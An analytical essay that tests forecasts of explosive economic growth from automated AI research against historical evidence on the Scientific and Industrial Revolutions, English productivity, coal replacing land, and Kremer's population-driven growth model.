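# What past speed-ups in science and technology imply for forecasts of automated AI research

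## What do forecasts of explosive growth claim, and why does history matter to them?

Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. World output, or gross world product, is the value of everything produced in a year, adjusted for inflation. It now grows by about 3% a year, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth, but in a little over two and a half years at 30%. Over fifteen years, it would grow about fiftyfold at 30%, compared with an increase of a little over half at 3%.

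Some economists and AI researchers think AI could cause such growth. Much of their argument depends on the automated researcher, an AI system that does the work of a human researcher with little or no supervision. Once one exists, its developers can run as many copies as their computers allow. If research drives technology and technology drives growth, multiplying the research workforce in this way might make growth accelerate. History matters because growth has accelerated before. Forecasters assume AI can reproduce the cause of that acceleration, but historians disagree about what the cause was.

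### Who expects it, and on what assumptions

Much of the recent debate starts from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%, based on a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth then follows. To count as sufficiently advanced, the AI must rapidly automate a very wide range of tasks in producing goods and services, in research, and in putting new technology to use. Without such AI, Davidson thought growth would probably slow, because the world's population, and with it the supply of researchers, will grow more slowly.

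Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at the institute Epoch AI, gave higher odds in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They weighed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against, and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. In one of their arguments, if about $15,000 of computing buys an AI that does an average American worker's job, an economy that saves a fifth of its income could add digital workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year without any advance in technology. The $15,000 comes from a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. With a guess ten times higher, they say, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

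*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several forecasts of rapid economic growth, some from people inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, speaks of 10–15% a year, which falls short of explosive growth. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner writes of 30% and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100% a year. Moll and Imas, who are economists, doubt all of these forecasts. Such growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy, consumers to keep spending on the goods that machines make, firms to find buyers and invest, AI-driven cyberattacks to do little damage, and AI to speed up technology by automating research. They think 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years,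 and have bet that growth in American output per head will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

The most prominent recent statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Davidson. It concerns AI itself and gives no figure for output. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less, and it concentrates on the software-driven kind, in which AI systems improve AI software on roughly the existing hardware. It estimates that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's do. It names four things that could hold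 the process back: research gets harder, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time.

### From researchers to growth

The belief that machines able to improve machines must set off an explosion goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow, since ideas may get harder to find. Simple algebra can show the conditions under which it would.

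Some of an economy's growth comes from more labour, land and capital. The rest is productivity growth, and over long periods economists put most of it down to better technology. To explain where better technology comes from, they use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. A common form, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, is

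g = θ R^λ A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort and A is the stock of ideas. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the pace. If it is lower, doubling effort less than doubles the pace, because some of the new researchers duplicate the work of others or get in their way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as ideas accumulate. A positive β means diminishing returns to research, so each further advance needs more effort than the last. The term θ (theta) covers everything else that affects how productive research effort is, and modellers usually hold it fixed.

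If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, each advance raises A, which shrinks the term A^(−β) and slows growth. To hold g steady, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time technology doubles. The size of that factor depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For the whole American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, each doubling of productivity needs nearly nine times the research effort of the one before.

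If the researchers are programs, and doubling the quality of the software doubles the research effort that the same computers supply, then R grows in proportion to A, and g becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement raises the rate of the next. This is superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time. A savings account would grow this way if its interest rate rose with the balance, instead of staying at a fixed 5%, which gives exponential growth. In the hyperbolic version, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity does that, so the equation must stop holding before then.

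Chan and colleagues rely on this loop for AI software, where they cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The economy-wide figure of 0.32 is far too low for this loop to be enough on its own, so forecasters of explosive output add another, in which higher output funds more machines, including AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the two loops together can be enough. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates as long as doubling all the machines raises output by somewhat more than 60%. If one could build a second copy of every factory and staff it with AI, output would rise by 100%.

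### Where history comes in

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, described the long-run record of economic growth in a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy. In his data, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400, and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold rises took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Davidson observes that naively extending the pattern gives 30% growth within a few decades. Roodman fitted a curve to the whole series from 10,000 BCE, and the curve reaches infinity in 2047. He did not mean the date literally, and an earlier forecast of this kind shows why. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968,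 at 2.1% a year, and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

The economic reason for such a curve is that any number of people can use an idea at once. In Roodman's example, one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology together produce one unit of output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills creates a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling the technology too makes each copy produce twice as much, so output reaches four. If this larger output is put back into all four inputs at the same rates, each input triples in the next round. Output then grows ninefold, from four to thirty-six, after growing fourfold in the first round.

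For this to work, labour has to grow when output does. Davidson argues that for most of history it did, because more ideas gave more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer had modelled this loop in 1993. It broke from about 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, and since 1900 output per head in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. An AI workforce would restore the loop, because investors can enlarge that workforce by spending money. Davidson therefore says "this time will be the same" in reply to the charge that forecasters are making an unjustified exception for AI.

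The evidence for this reading is weaker than the smooth curve suggests. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so the early output figures are largely population estimates multiplied by a bare living, $400 a head in the case of 10,000 BCE. They therefore add little evidence, beyond the population estimates, that output sped up. The curve also fits badly at the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machine production and sustained growth that began in Britain in about 1760. When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated later growth many times, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also far above what earlier data implied, and output since 1990 has been below it. Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth describe a structural change around the Industrial Revolution, which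 suggests that growth stepped up once and did not accelerate smoothly. If that is right, there is no smooth curve to extend, only a single event whose particular causes AI may or may not share.

Sceptics also appeal to history. Several of the economists whose views the Forecasting Research Institute collected for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. China averaged 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, but it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out the growth rates of 1400 and 1900, each of which was faster than any before it. That is a fair answer to someone who calls explosive growth impossible, but it doesn't show that explosive growth is likely.

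Part of the case for explosive growth does not depend on history. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that if institutions mattered more than the number of people, one should be less sure that a larger workforce will bring explosive growth, but they would still find the basic argument persuasive even if it explained the past badly. This seems right for their calculation about cheap digital workers, which requires no discoveries. It is harder to accept for a forecast that depends on research, because the only available values for λ and β come from the past.

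Scholars explain past speed-ups in different ways. Some economists credit larger populations, because more people had more ideas and everybody could use them. Other scholars stress communication, because printing and cheaper post carried an idea to people who could improve on it. Instruments such as the telescope, the microscope and the air pump let investigators study things that nobody could see or produce before. Economists such as Douglass North and Daron Acemoglu put institutions first, arguing that people invent and invest more where law and custom let them keep the reward. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that innovations could follow one another in a self-generating process only once people could explain scientifically why they worked (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Joel Mokyr*, 2025).

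These causes would enter the equation at different points. More people means a larger R. Better communication should raise λ, since researchers who hear of one another's work duplicate less of it. New instruments would raise θ. Institutions might also raise θ, or draw a larger share of the population into research. Mokyr's explanations amount to a lower β, because someone who knows why a process works can keep improving it after trial and error stops yielding gains. A forecaster who multiplies only R assumes that θ, λ and β will be no worse when R is a million times larger and consists of software. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that economists have checked these equations only against growth of a few per cent a year.

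So for each cause of a past speed-up, we need to know how it affected the pace of discovery, how good the evidence for that is, and whether automated researchers would supply it. The fact that a cause came before a speed-up is only weak evidence that it contributed. The forecast can still hold if automated researchers don't supply a cause that the world already has, such as printing. But it may fail if something needs to grow along with the researchers and does not.

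### Faster AI research, faster science, faster growth

AI research can clearly speed up without science in general or the economy doing the same. Writers on AI often take evidence of faster AI research as evidence of faster science, and either one as evidence of faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Yet world output is still growing by about 3% a year. The paper separates "narrow" capabilities, which help AI systems improve AI, from "broad" ones, which the rest of the economy would pay for, and points out that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones.

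Most science also requires work outside a computer. Chan and colleagues, though alarmed about an intelligence explosion, acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because scientists must still run experiments, manufacturers must set up supply chains for special materials, and both must satisfy regulators.

Faster technological progress does not necessarily bring equally fast economic growth. Moll and Imas believe the explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but still expect single-digit growth. Trammell and Korinek review the economic models and conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. However, in a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026),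 fully automating software research, with only 5% automation elsewhere, sends growth to infinity within six years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 only in the extreme scenario, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work.

The same distinction applies to past speed-ups. The Scientific Revolution, the change in European natural science between about 1550 and 1700, was a speed-up in science. The Industrial Revolution, which began about sixty years after the Scientific Revolution ended, was a speed-up in output. Anyone who cites the two together as a precedent for automated research has to show that the first helped cause the second.

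## When did innovation speed up, and did it cause the growth that followed?

The Scientific Revolution could have helped cause the Industrial Revolution only if the dates fit, and both sets of dates are disputed. Historians disagree about whether the Scientific Revolution was a single event. Economists disagree about when England's economy began to grow, and a careful recent estimate puts the start around 1600, before most of the new science.

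### The new science and the quarrel over its name

Textbooks usually begin the Scientific Revolution in 1543, when the Polish astronomer Nicolaus Copernicus published a book that put the Sun, rather than the Earth, at the centre of the planets' motion. In 1610 the Italian mathematician Galileo Galilei reported using a telescope to see moons circling Jupiter, so not everything in the sky moved round the Earth. In 1628 the English physician William Harvey argued that the heart keeps pumping the same blood round the body. The period usually ends with Isaac Newton's *Principia* of 1687, in which he used one law of gravitation to explain both the fall of a stone and the orbit of the Moon.

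The name "Scientific Revolution" dates from the twentieth century, and Omodeo's *Ideologies of the Scientific Revolution* traces how historians adopted it and then disagreed about it. Alexandre Koyré, who did much to establish it, described a "mutation" in human thought, the work of a few great minds, and denied that society or technology played any part. Marxist historians looked for causes outside the mind. Boris Hessen, a Soviet historian, told a London congress in 1931 that economic needs set technical problems, which in turn set scientific ones. On Hessen's account, mechanics advanced in the seventeenth century because scholars had machines to think about, while the science of heat lagged because steam engines were still crude. Edgar Zilsel credited early capitalism, which brought scholars together with skilled craftsmen. If Hessen and Zilsel were right, some of the causation ran from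 the economy to science.

Both camps believed that modern science began at a particular time and place. Medievalists such as Pierre Duhem and Anneliese Maier had long doubted this. They argued that the idea of inertia, central to Galileo and Newton, grew out of medieval university debates about what keeps a thrown object moving. From the 1980s the doubts spread. The sociologist Steven Shapin opened a 1996 introduction to the Scientific Revolution by saying there had been no such thing, though the book still covered most of the usual topics. Historians of regions outside Europe objected that the story made Europe the only place where knowledge grew.

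Omodeo thinks the concept of a Scientific Revolution justified European power over other continents, but would not discard it. Sixteenth-century writers already believed they had overtaken the ancients, and cited gunpowder, the compass and the printing press as proof. Teich (2015) defends the term more directly in *The Scientific Revolution Revisited*. Teich argues that between about 1550 and 1700 Europeans developed the way of studying nature that scientists everywhere now share, which is why an Indian and an Italian scientist could swap jobs without trouble over basic concepts.

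Teich's case for a real change in method seems sound. But these scholars argue about ideas, methods and causes, not about a rate, so forecasters can't get from them an estimate of how much discovery sped up after 1543 to compare with the figures for output. And if the medievalists are right, science sped up over several centuries, with no obvious date from which to start counting.

### England from 1250 to 1870

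Wages and population are easier to measure. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses them to estimate productivity growth in England over six centuries. Its wage series, compiled by the economic historian Gregory Clark, gives the real pay of unskilled building workers, who were freer than most villagers to sell their labour. Its population estimates come from Wrigley and colleagues from 1540 onwards, and for earlier centuries from a series Clark based on village and manor records and penny tithe payments. All the figures are ten-year averages.

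Wages alone are a misleading guide to productivity growth in this period because plague also affected them. The Black Death of 1348 and the epidemics around it halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose steeply. This could have happened without any improvement in farming, because the survivors had more land each and so an extra worker produced more. As the population recovered up to 1600, wages fell again. By 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which is hard to explain if productivity had grown in between.

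In their simplest version, Bouscasse and colleagues write the wage as

w = φ + a − αl

Here w, a and l are the logarithms of the wage, productivity and the number of workers, and φ is a constant. The coefficient α measures how far extra workers push the wage down when the amount of land is fixed. Anyone who knows α can work out productivity from wages and population. For example, if the population doubled while wages held steady, and α was 0.7, productivity must have risen by about 62%.

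They estimate α from the Black Death, because it killed people for reasons that had nothing to do with technology. Dividing the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the change in population gives 0.70, meaning that 1% fewer workers raised wages by about 0.7%. They skip the 1350s because Parliament capped wages at their pre-plague level in 1351. As a check, they also estimate α from all six centuries at once, using a model in which plagues strike at random and population grows faster when incomes rise, and get nearly the same value.

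Estimates for England show no productivity growth between 1250 and 1600. Productivity then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860, or about 0.2% and 0.5% a year. At those rates, productivity would double in about 350 years and 140 years. World output now grows more in one year than English productivity did in a typical decade of the eighteenth century.

These figures could plausibly range from 1% to 4% a decade for the first period of growth and from 3% to 8% for the second. The statistical model allows growth to start anywhere between 1550 and 1800 and puts the most likely date at 1600, though its simplest version gives about a one in four chance that growth began after 1680. If people worked more days a year after 1600, as some historians believe, the two rates rise to 3% and 6%. The economists also assume that employers paid workers what an extra worker added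 to output, which is a strong assumption for medieval England.

Clark's own estimates are very different, with productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Clark conceded that the swings in the series were inexplicable unless they came from measurement errors. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to a mistake that produced a false drop of more than a fifth in the 1540s. Other work agrees better with their estimates. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that farm productivity was 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500, compared with the 95% that Bouscasse and colleagues found for the whole economy. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi found that the share of English workers employed in farming began its long fall around 1600.

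If the date is right, productivity began to grow before most of the Scientific Revolution had happened. In 1600 nobody had pointed a telescope at the sky, and Newton was not born until 1642. Copernicus's book had been in print since 1543, but its astronomy did not help farmers grow more wheat. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest other possible causes. Henry VIII had confiscated the monasteries' land and sold it, and printing and literacy had spread. Overseas trade was also expanding, which probably explains why London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. So much changed in England at about this time that the date alone cannot identify the cause, but it does count against explanations that start with the political settlement of 1688. The new science could still have contributed to the faster growth after 1800.

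### Coal and the falling weight of land

Productivity contributed less to that later acceleration than it seems to. Output depends on labour, capital and land. The weight of each input is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone grows by 1%. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land had a weight of 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution, so with land fixed, doubling labour and capital raised output by only about 38%. By 1860 the weight of land had fallen to 0.29, and the same doubling raised output by about 64%.

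They infer the fall mainly from rents. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and its stock of buildings and machines also grew fast. With so many more people and machines using the same amount of land, rents should have soared, but they rose only modestly, so production must have come to depend less on land.

Coal and the steam engine made this possible. An economy without them gets most of its energy from land, as food for people, fodder for animals and wood for fires. In 1700 England and Wales used 169 petajoules of energy a year, half of it already from coal. By 1850 they used 1,835 petajoules, 92% of it from coal, while energy from all other sources had less than doubled. To replace that coal with firewood and horses, the country would have needed far more land than it had.

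To see how much this matters, Bouscasse and colleagues ran the calculation three ways.

| What the calculation includes | Productivity growth from 1600 to about 1800 | Productivity growth after 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% a decade (0.4% a year) | 19% a decade (1.8% a year) |
| Capital as well, with land's weight constant | 3% a decade (0.3% a year) | 16% a decade (1.5% a year) |
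| Capital as well, with land's weight falling after 1760 | 2% a decade (0.2% a year) | 5% a decade (0.5% a year) |

The last row is their preferred estimate. Allowing for the economy's declining dependence on land removes about two-thirds of the productivity growth found when land's weight is held constant. With a constant weight, estimated growth jumps to 16% a decade, and a researcher might conclude that invention had sped up sharply.

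The distinction is partly a matter of accounting, as Bouscasse and colleagues accept. Whether the steam engine counts as productivity growth or as a change in the economy's structure depends on how detailed the model is, and the engine had to be invented either way. The distinction is still useful because a better plough raises output once, while an invention that makes a fixed input less necessary also raises the return on every later addition of people, machines and knowledge. In their model, the same productivity growth of 6% a decade eventually makes real wages four times as high if land keeps its old weight and eighteen times as high if land has its 1860 weight.

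Productivity rose for decades before real wages, which fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. Friedrich Engels blamed employers for keeping the profits. Bouscasse and colleagues blame population growth, which outpaced productivity gains while land was still very important to production.

### Why the machines appeared in Britain

Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) starts from prices to explain why people invented machines that burned coal and saved labour, and why they did so in Britain. In eighteenth-century Britain, wages were remarkably high and energy remarkably cheap. The steam engine, the coke-fired blast furnace and two spinning machines, the jenny and the water frame, all used more capital and coal for each worker.

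Suppose a machine costs £20 a year to own and run and does the work of two people. It saves money where a worker costs £15 a year and loses money where a worker costs £8. Inventing the machine is also expensive, so an inventor will bother only if enough buyers would profit from it. Allen's VoxEU summary of the argument gives the example of kilns. English builders let the heat escape because coal was cheap, while Chinese builders, who paid more for fuel, passed the hot air through a series of chambers to use most of its heat. British firms kept improving their labour-saving machines until they were profitable even in countries with low wages.

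The main objection concerns spinning, one of the first industries to mechanise. Women and children did most of the hand spinning. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider (2019) collected evidence of spinners' pay and output from the late sixteenth century to the early nineteenth, and found that both were low. If hand spinners were cheap to employ, the wish to save on their wages can't explain the spinning jenny.

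Allen replied that Humphries and Schneider know what the women earned but not how many hours they worked, so they can't say whether hourly pay was low. He added that many of their output figures come from schools and charities, which took people in because they were unproductive. These criticisms are fair, but missing records of hours don't show that hourly pay was high. In any case, an employer cares about the cost of a pound of yarn, and a slow spinner on low pay may cost as much per pound as a fast one on high pay. High British wages may also have been partly due to skill, as Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda argue, in which case the skill could have mattered more than the wages.

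Even if Allen is right, his theory doesn't explain how growth began, because productivity had been rising for well over a century when the machines appeared. Bouscasse and colleagues use the theory to explain how growth continued and why it made land less important.

Allen's argument transfers easily to AI because it depends on relative prices. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. For a firm deciding whether to replace people with machines, a collapse in the price of the machines has the same effect as a rise in wages. But coal was expensive to move, so it was cheap only near the mines, while a firm almost anywhere can buy AI over the internet. Other countries might therefore catch up with the first adopters sooner than they did in the nineteenth century.

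### The delay between science and growth

The English record doesn't settle whether the new science caused the growth that followed. Productivity growth began too early for most of that science to have started it, and the economy's declining dependence on land accounts for much of the later acceleration. The gap of more than 120 years between the *Principia* and the acceleration of about 1810 is therefore not good evidence that growth would take generations to follow a burst of science from automated researchers.

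The time between a technology's arrival and its effect on productivity is a better guide. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power brought Britain large gains only after 1830, though James Watt's engines had been on sale since the 1770s. Crafts attributed the delay to the small share of the economy made up by industries that used steam. If an industry makes up 2% of output, doubling its productivity raises total output by only about 2%. Computers also spread for years before economists could detect their effect in the productivity figures, but their gains then came faster and were larger than steam's.

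Kishtainy thinks AI may take effect faster than earlier technologies of this kind, but notes that its contribution to productivity was still modest at the end of 2025. Official figures may miss some of that contribution. Epoch AI estimates that American statistics leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, which understates the country's growth by about 0.3 percentage points. That is a large error in growth statistics, but very small compared with growth of 30% a year.

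Automated researchers would shorten the part of the delay spent on invention. They would do less to shorten the time firms need to rebuild factories and retrain staff, unless AI took over that work too. The length of the delay therefore depends largely on how much of the economy AI can enter, which also determines whether labour can become less important to production, as land did.

### Can AI do to labour what coal did to land?

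*Explosive growth from substitution* (2026) bases a forecast on the finding about land. It argues that English towns and small-scale industry grew from 1600 to 1800, but land limited their growth. Around 1800, steam power let producers do without much of the land, and growth took off. Labour is the fixed input today, because investment alone cannot enlarge the workforce. If AI can replace labour as coal replaced land, output could grow much faster even if the rate of discovery did not rise. The essay contrasts this with the adoption of farming thousands of years ago, which raised productivity just as much but left the economy as dependent on land as before.

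Labour's weight in the American economy is about 0.6, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 article by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. So if the workforce stays the same, doubling all the capital raises output by about 32%. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for accelerating growth was that doubling the machines should raise output by somewhat more than 60%. By this rough calculation, the replacement of labour would have to cut its weight roughly in half, to about 0.3. Land's weight fell by almost the same proportion between 1760 and 1860.

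In theory, then, a change about as large as one England has already been through would be enough for explosive growth. But England's change took a century, and its growth never came near explosive. British output grew by roughly 2% a year in the early nineteenth century, a fifteenth of the 30% that forecasters have in mind. One reason is that once land no longer limited the economy, labour did, and the population was growing by only about 1% a year. If AI removed the need for labour, something else would become scarce. According to the essay, AI would have to wait for chips, power stations and other physical capital, so a software-driven intelligence explosion would not by itself transform the economy.

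Labour shows little sign so far of losing its importance. Land's decline showed up in modest rents, and labour's would show up as a fall in the share of income that goes to workers. According to the essay, that share has barely fallen in the 2020s. Labour also has far more uses than farmland did, and as people get richer they spend more on services such as health care, which need a lot of labour. The essay proposes measuring how much labour goes into AI's supply chain, from chip design to electricity, and says that nobody has seriously tried. A steady labour share is good evidence that AI has not yet replaced workers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about what AI will do once it can perform whole jobs.

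Erdil and Barnett reach a similar view without using evidence from England. They think AI will raise growth mainly by doing ordinary work and only secondarily by doing research. Between 1988 and 2022, American productivity grew by 0.8% a year, faster than in England at the height of the Industrial Revolution, and output per hour of work grew by 1.9% a year. Research by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and they credit publicly funded research with about another 0.2 points. Research therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth in output per hour, while about half came from giving workers more equipment.

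A fifth is probably too low an estimate of research's share of growth. Firms buy more equipment partly because better technology makes it worth having, so some of the growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to equipment began with research. Accounting for this with the textbook growth model, with labour's weight at 0.6, raises the share to about a third, which still leaves most growth to other causes. The estimate also describes an economy in which researchers are scarce, and automated research would make them far less so.

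Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before other work. They judged that only six of fourteen tasks that medical scientists perform require abstract reasoning alone, and that only one of the five most important tasks does. The rest involve work such as handling tissue samples, running equipment and directing long studies. Erdil and Barnett argue that an AI able to do all of that could do most other jobs too.

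This argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for AI research. AI researchers run their experiments on computers, face little regulation, and are among the best-paid workers in the world. On Allen's reasoning, employers gain most from replacing the most expensive labour, so AI companies have a strong motive to automate their own researchers first. AI software could then improve quickly for some time while people still did most other work.

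## Did more people produce more ideas, and do copies of an AI count as people?

Of all the proposed causes of past speed-ups, population growth applies most directly to AI. If growth accelerated because more people had more ideas, and a copy of an AI system can have ideas as a person can, then running millions of copies should accelerate growth again. The evidence that population growth caused the acceleration depends largely on one economic model and on guesses about how many people were alive thousands of years ago. Whether AI copies can stand in for people depends on what the extra people contributed.

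### Why growth might rise with population

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the model from two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population grows until its people are poor again. Write output as

Y = A p^α

where A is the level of technology and p is the number of people. The amount of land never changes, so it drops out. The exponent α is labour's weight, which is below 1 because newcomers have to share the same land. (The α in the wage equation for England was 1 minus this quantity.)

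Income per head is then A p^(α−1), which falls as the population rises. When people have more than they need to live on, more of their children survive and the population grows. When they have less, it shrinks. It therefore settles where income per head equals the subsistence level ȳ, which happens at

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so doubling the level of technology lets the same land support eight times as many people at the same subsistence income. A 1% improvement in technology raises population by about 3%, or by about 1/(1−α)% for other values of α.

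Kremer's second assumption is that each person has the same chance of a useful idea however many other people there are, and that everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas. If an idea improves technology by a given percentage, technology grows at the rate qp, where q measures how inventive one person is. In the idea production function, this means treating the whole population as researchers and setting λ to 1 and β to 0. Combining the two assumptions gives

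growth rate of population = qp / (1−α)

Only p changes on the right-hand side, so the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population. Suppose a population of 100 million grows by 0.1% a year. At 200 million it will grow by 0.2% a year, and at 400 million by 0.4%. The first doubling takes 500 years, the second 250 and the third 125. The tenth takes less than a year, and the population becomes infinite a thousand years after the start. At a steady 0.1%, every doubling would take 693 years.

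Kremer did not expect this to go on forever. In a fuller version of the model, population growth has an upper limit. Once technology improves faster than that limit, income per head rises above subsistence and the birth rate eventually falls, as it has in practice.

### Kremer's evidence

Kremer's world population series starts a million years ago, with about 125,000 members of the early human species *Homo erectus*, and ends in 1990 with 5.3 billion people. Kremer split it into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each with its growth rate during the period. On average, each extra billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point a year faster, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62% when Kremer gave long periods more weight, though the half-point estimate hardly changed. If technology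 had improved at a pace unrelated to the number of people, growth rates would not have risen with population.

Kremer shows that if the acceleration came only from each invention making the next one easier, and not from more people, that effect would have to be implausibly strong. With α at two-thirds, every doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much.

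Kremer's more striking evidence compares regions that lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last Ice Age, rising seas flooded the land bridges between continents. For more than eleven thousand years, people in the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island had almost no chance to learn from each other. If all five regions began with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have been the most advanced when Europeans reconnected them after 1492.

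| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 |

The regions' levels of technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had also stopped making bone tools, which suggests that small populations can lose skills. The people of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to population, the four regions that still had people would have ranked in this order by chance only one time in 24.

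The ranking is good evidence that size mattered, but not that it mattered because of the number of inventors. A larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates, and five regions are too few to separate these effects. The model also fits the population densities less well than it fits the ranking. Kremer's model matched the Old World's density only if population sped up growth about six times as strongly as it does in the world series. Even then, it predicted only a sixth of the actual density of the Americas.

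Population also does not explain where the Industrial Revolution began. By Kremer's figures, China had 225 million people in 1750 and Europe 140 million, but the new machines appeared in England, which had about 6 million. Kremer answers that ideas cross borders, so a small country like Belgium can become rich by using other people's inventions. Institutions also make some peoples more inventive than others, and Kremer expects these differences to average out only over very long periods. The model therefore describes the whole world over thousands of years, while forecasts of explosive growth concern the next decade or two. On Kremer's account, population is a poor guide to such short periods, although no past change in population was as large or as sudden as the one forecasters expect from AI.

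### Did growth accelerate smoothly or jump once?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel looked for the sources of Kremer's early population figures. As far as Garfinkel could tell, all the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book that was already decades old. Garfinkel also examined archaeological estimates that economists had not used before. The best-founded ones fit a smooth acceleration slightly less well than a single step up in growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel also suspects that invention drove less of the growth before modern times than Kremer's model assumes.

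Kremer anticipated some of these objections. He argued that random errors in the population figures should hide a link between size and growth, since underestimating one year's population makes the growth that follows look too fast. A more serious risk was that scholars had filled the gaps in the record with their own theories. Kremer replied that his main source, the historians McEvedy and Jones, thought population jumped after a great invention and then levelled off, which would count against a smooth acceleration. That answers the charge that the evidence is circular, but if the early figures are guesses, a regression on them still mostly measures what the guessers believed.

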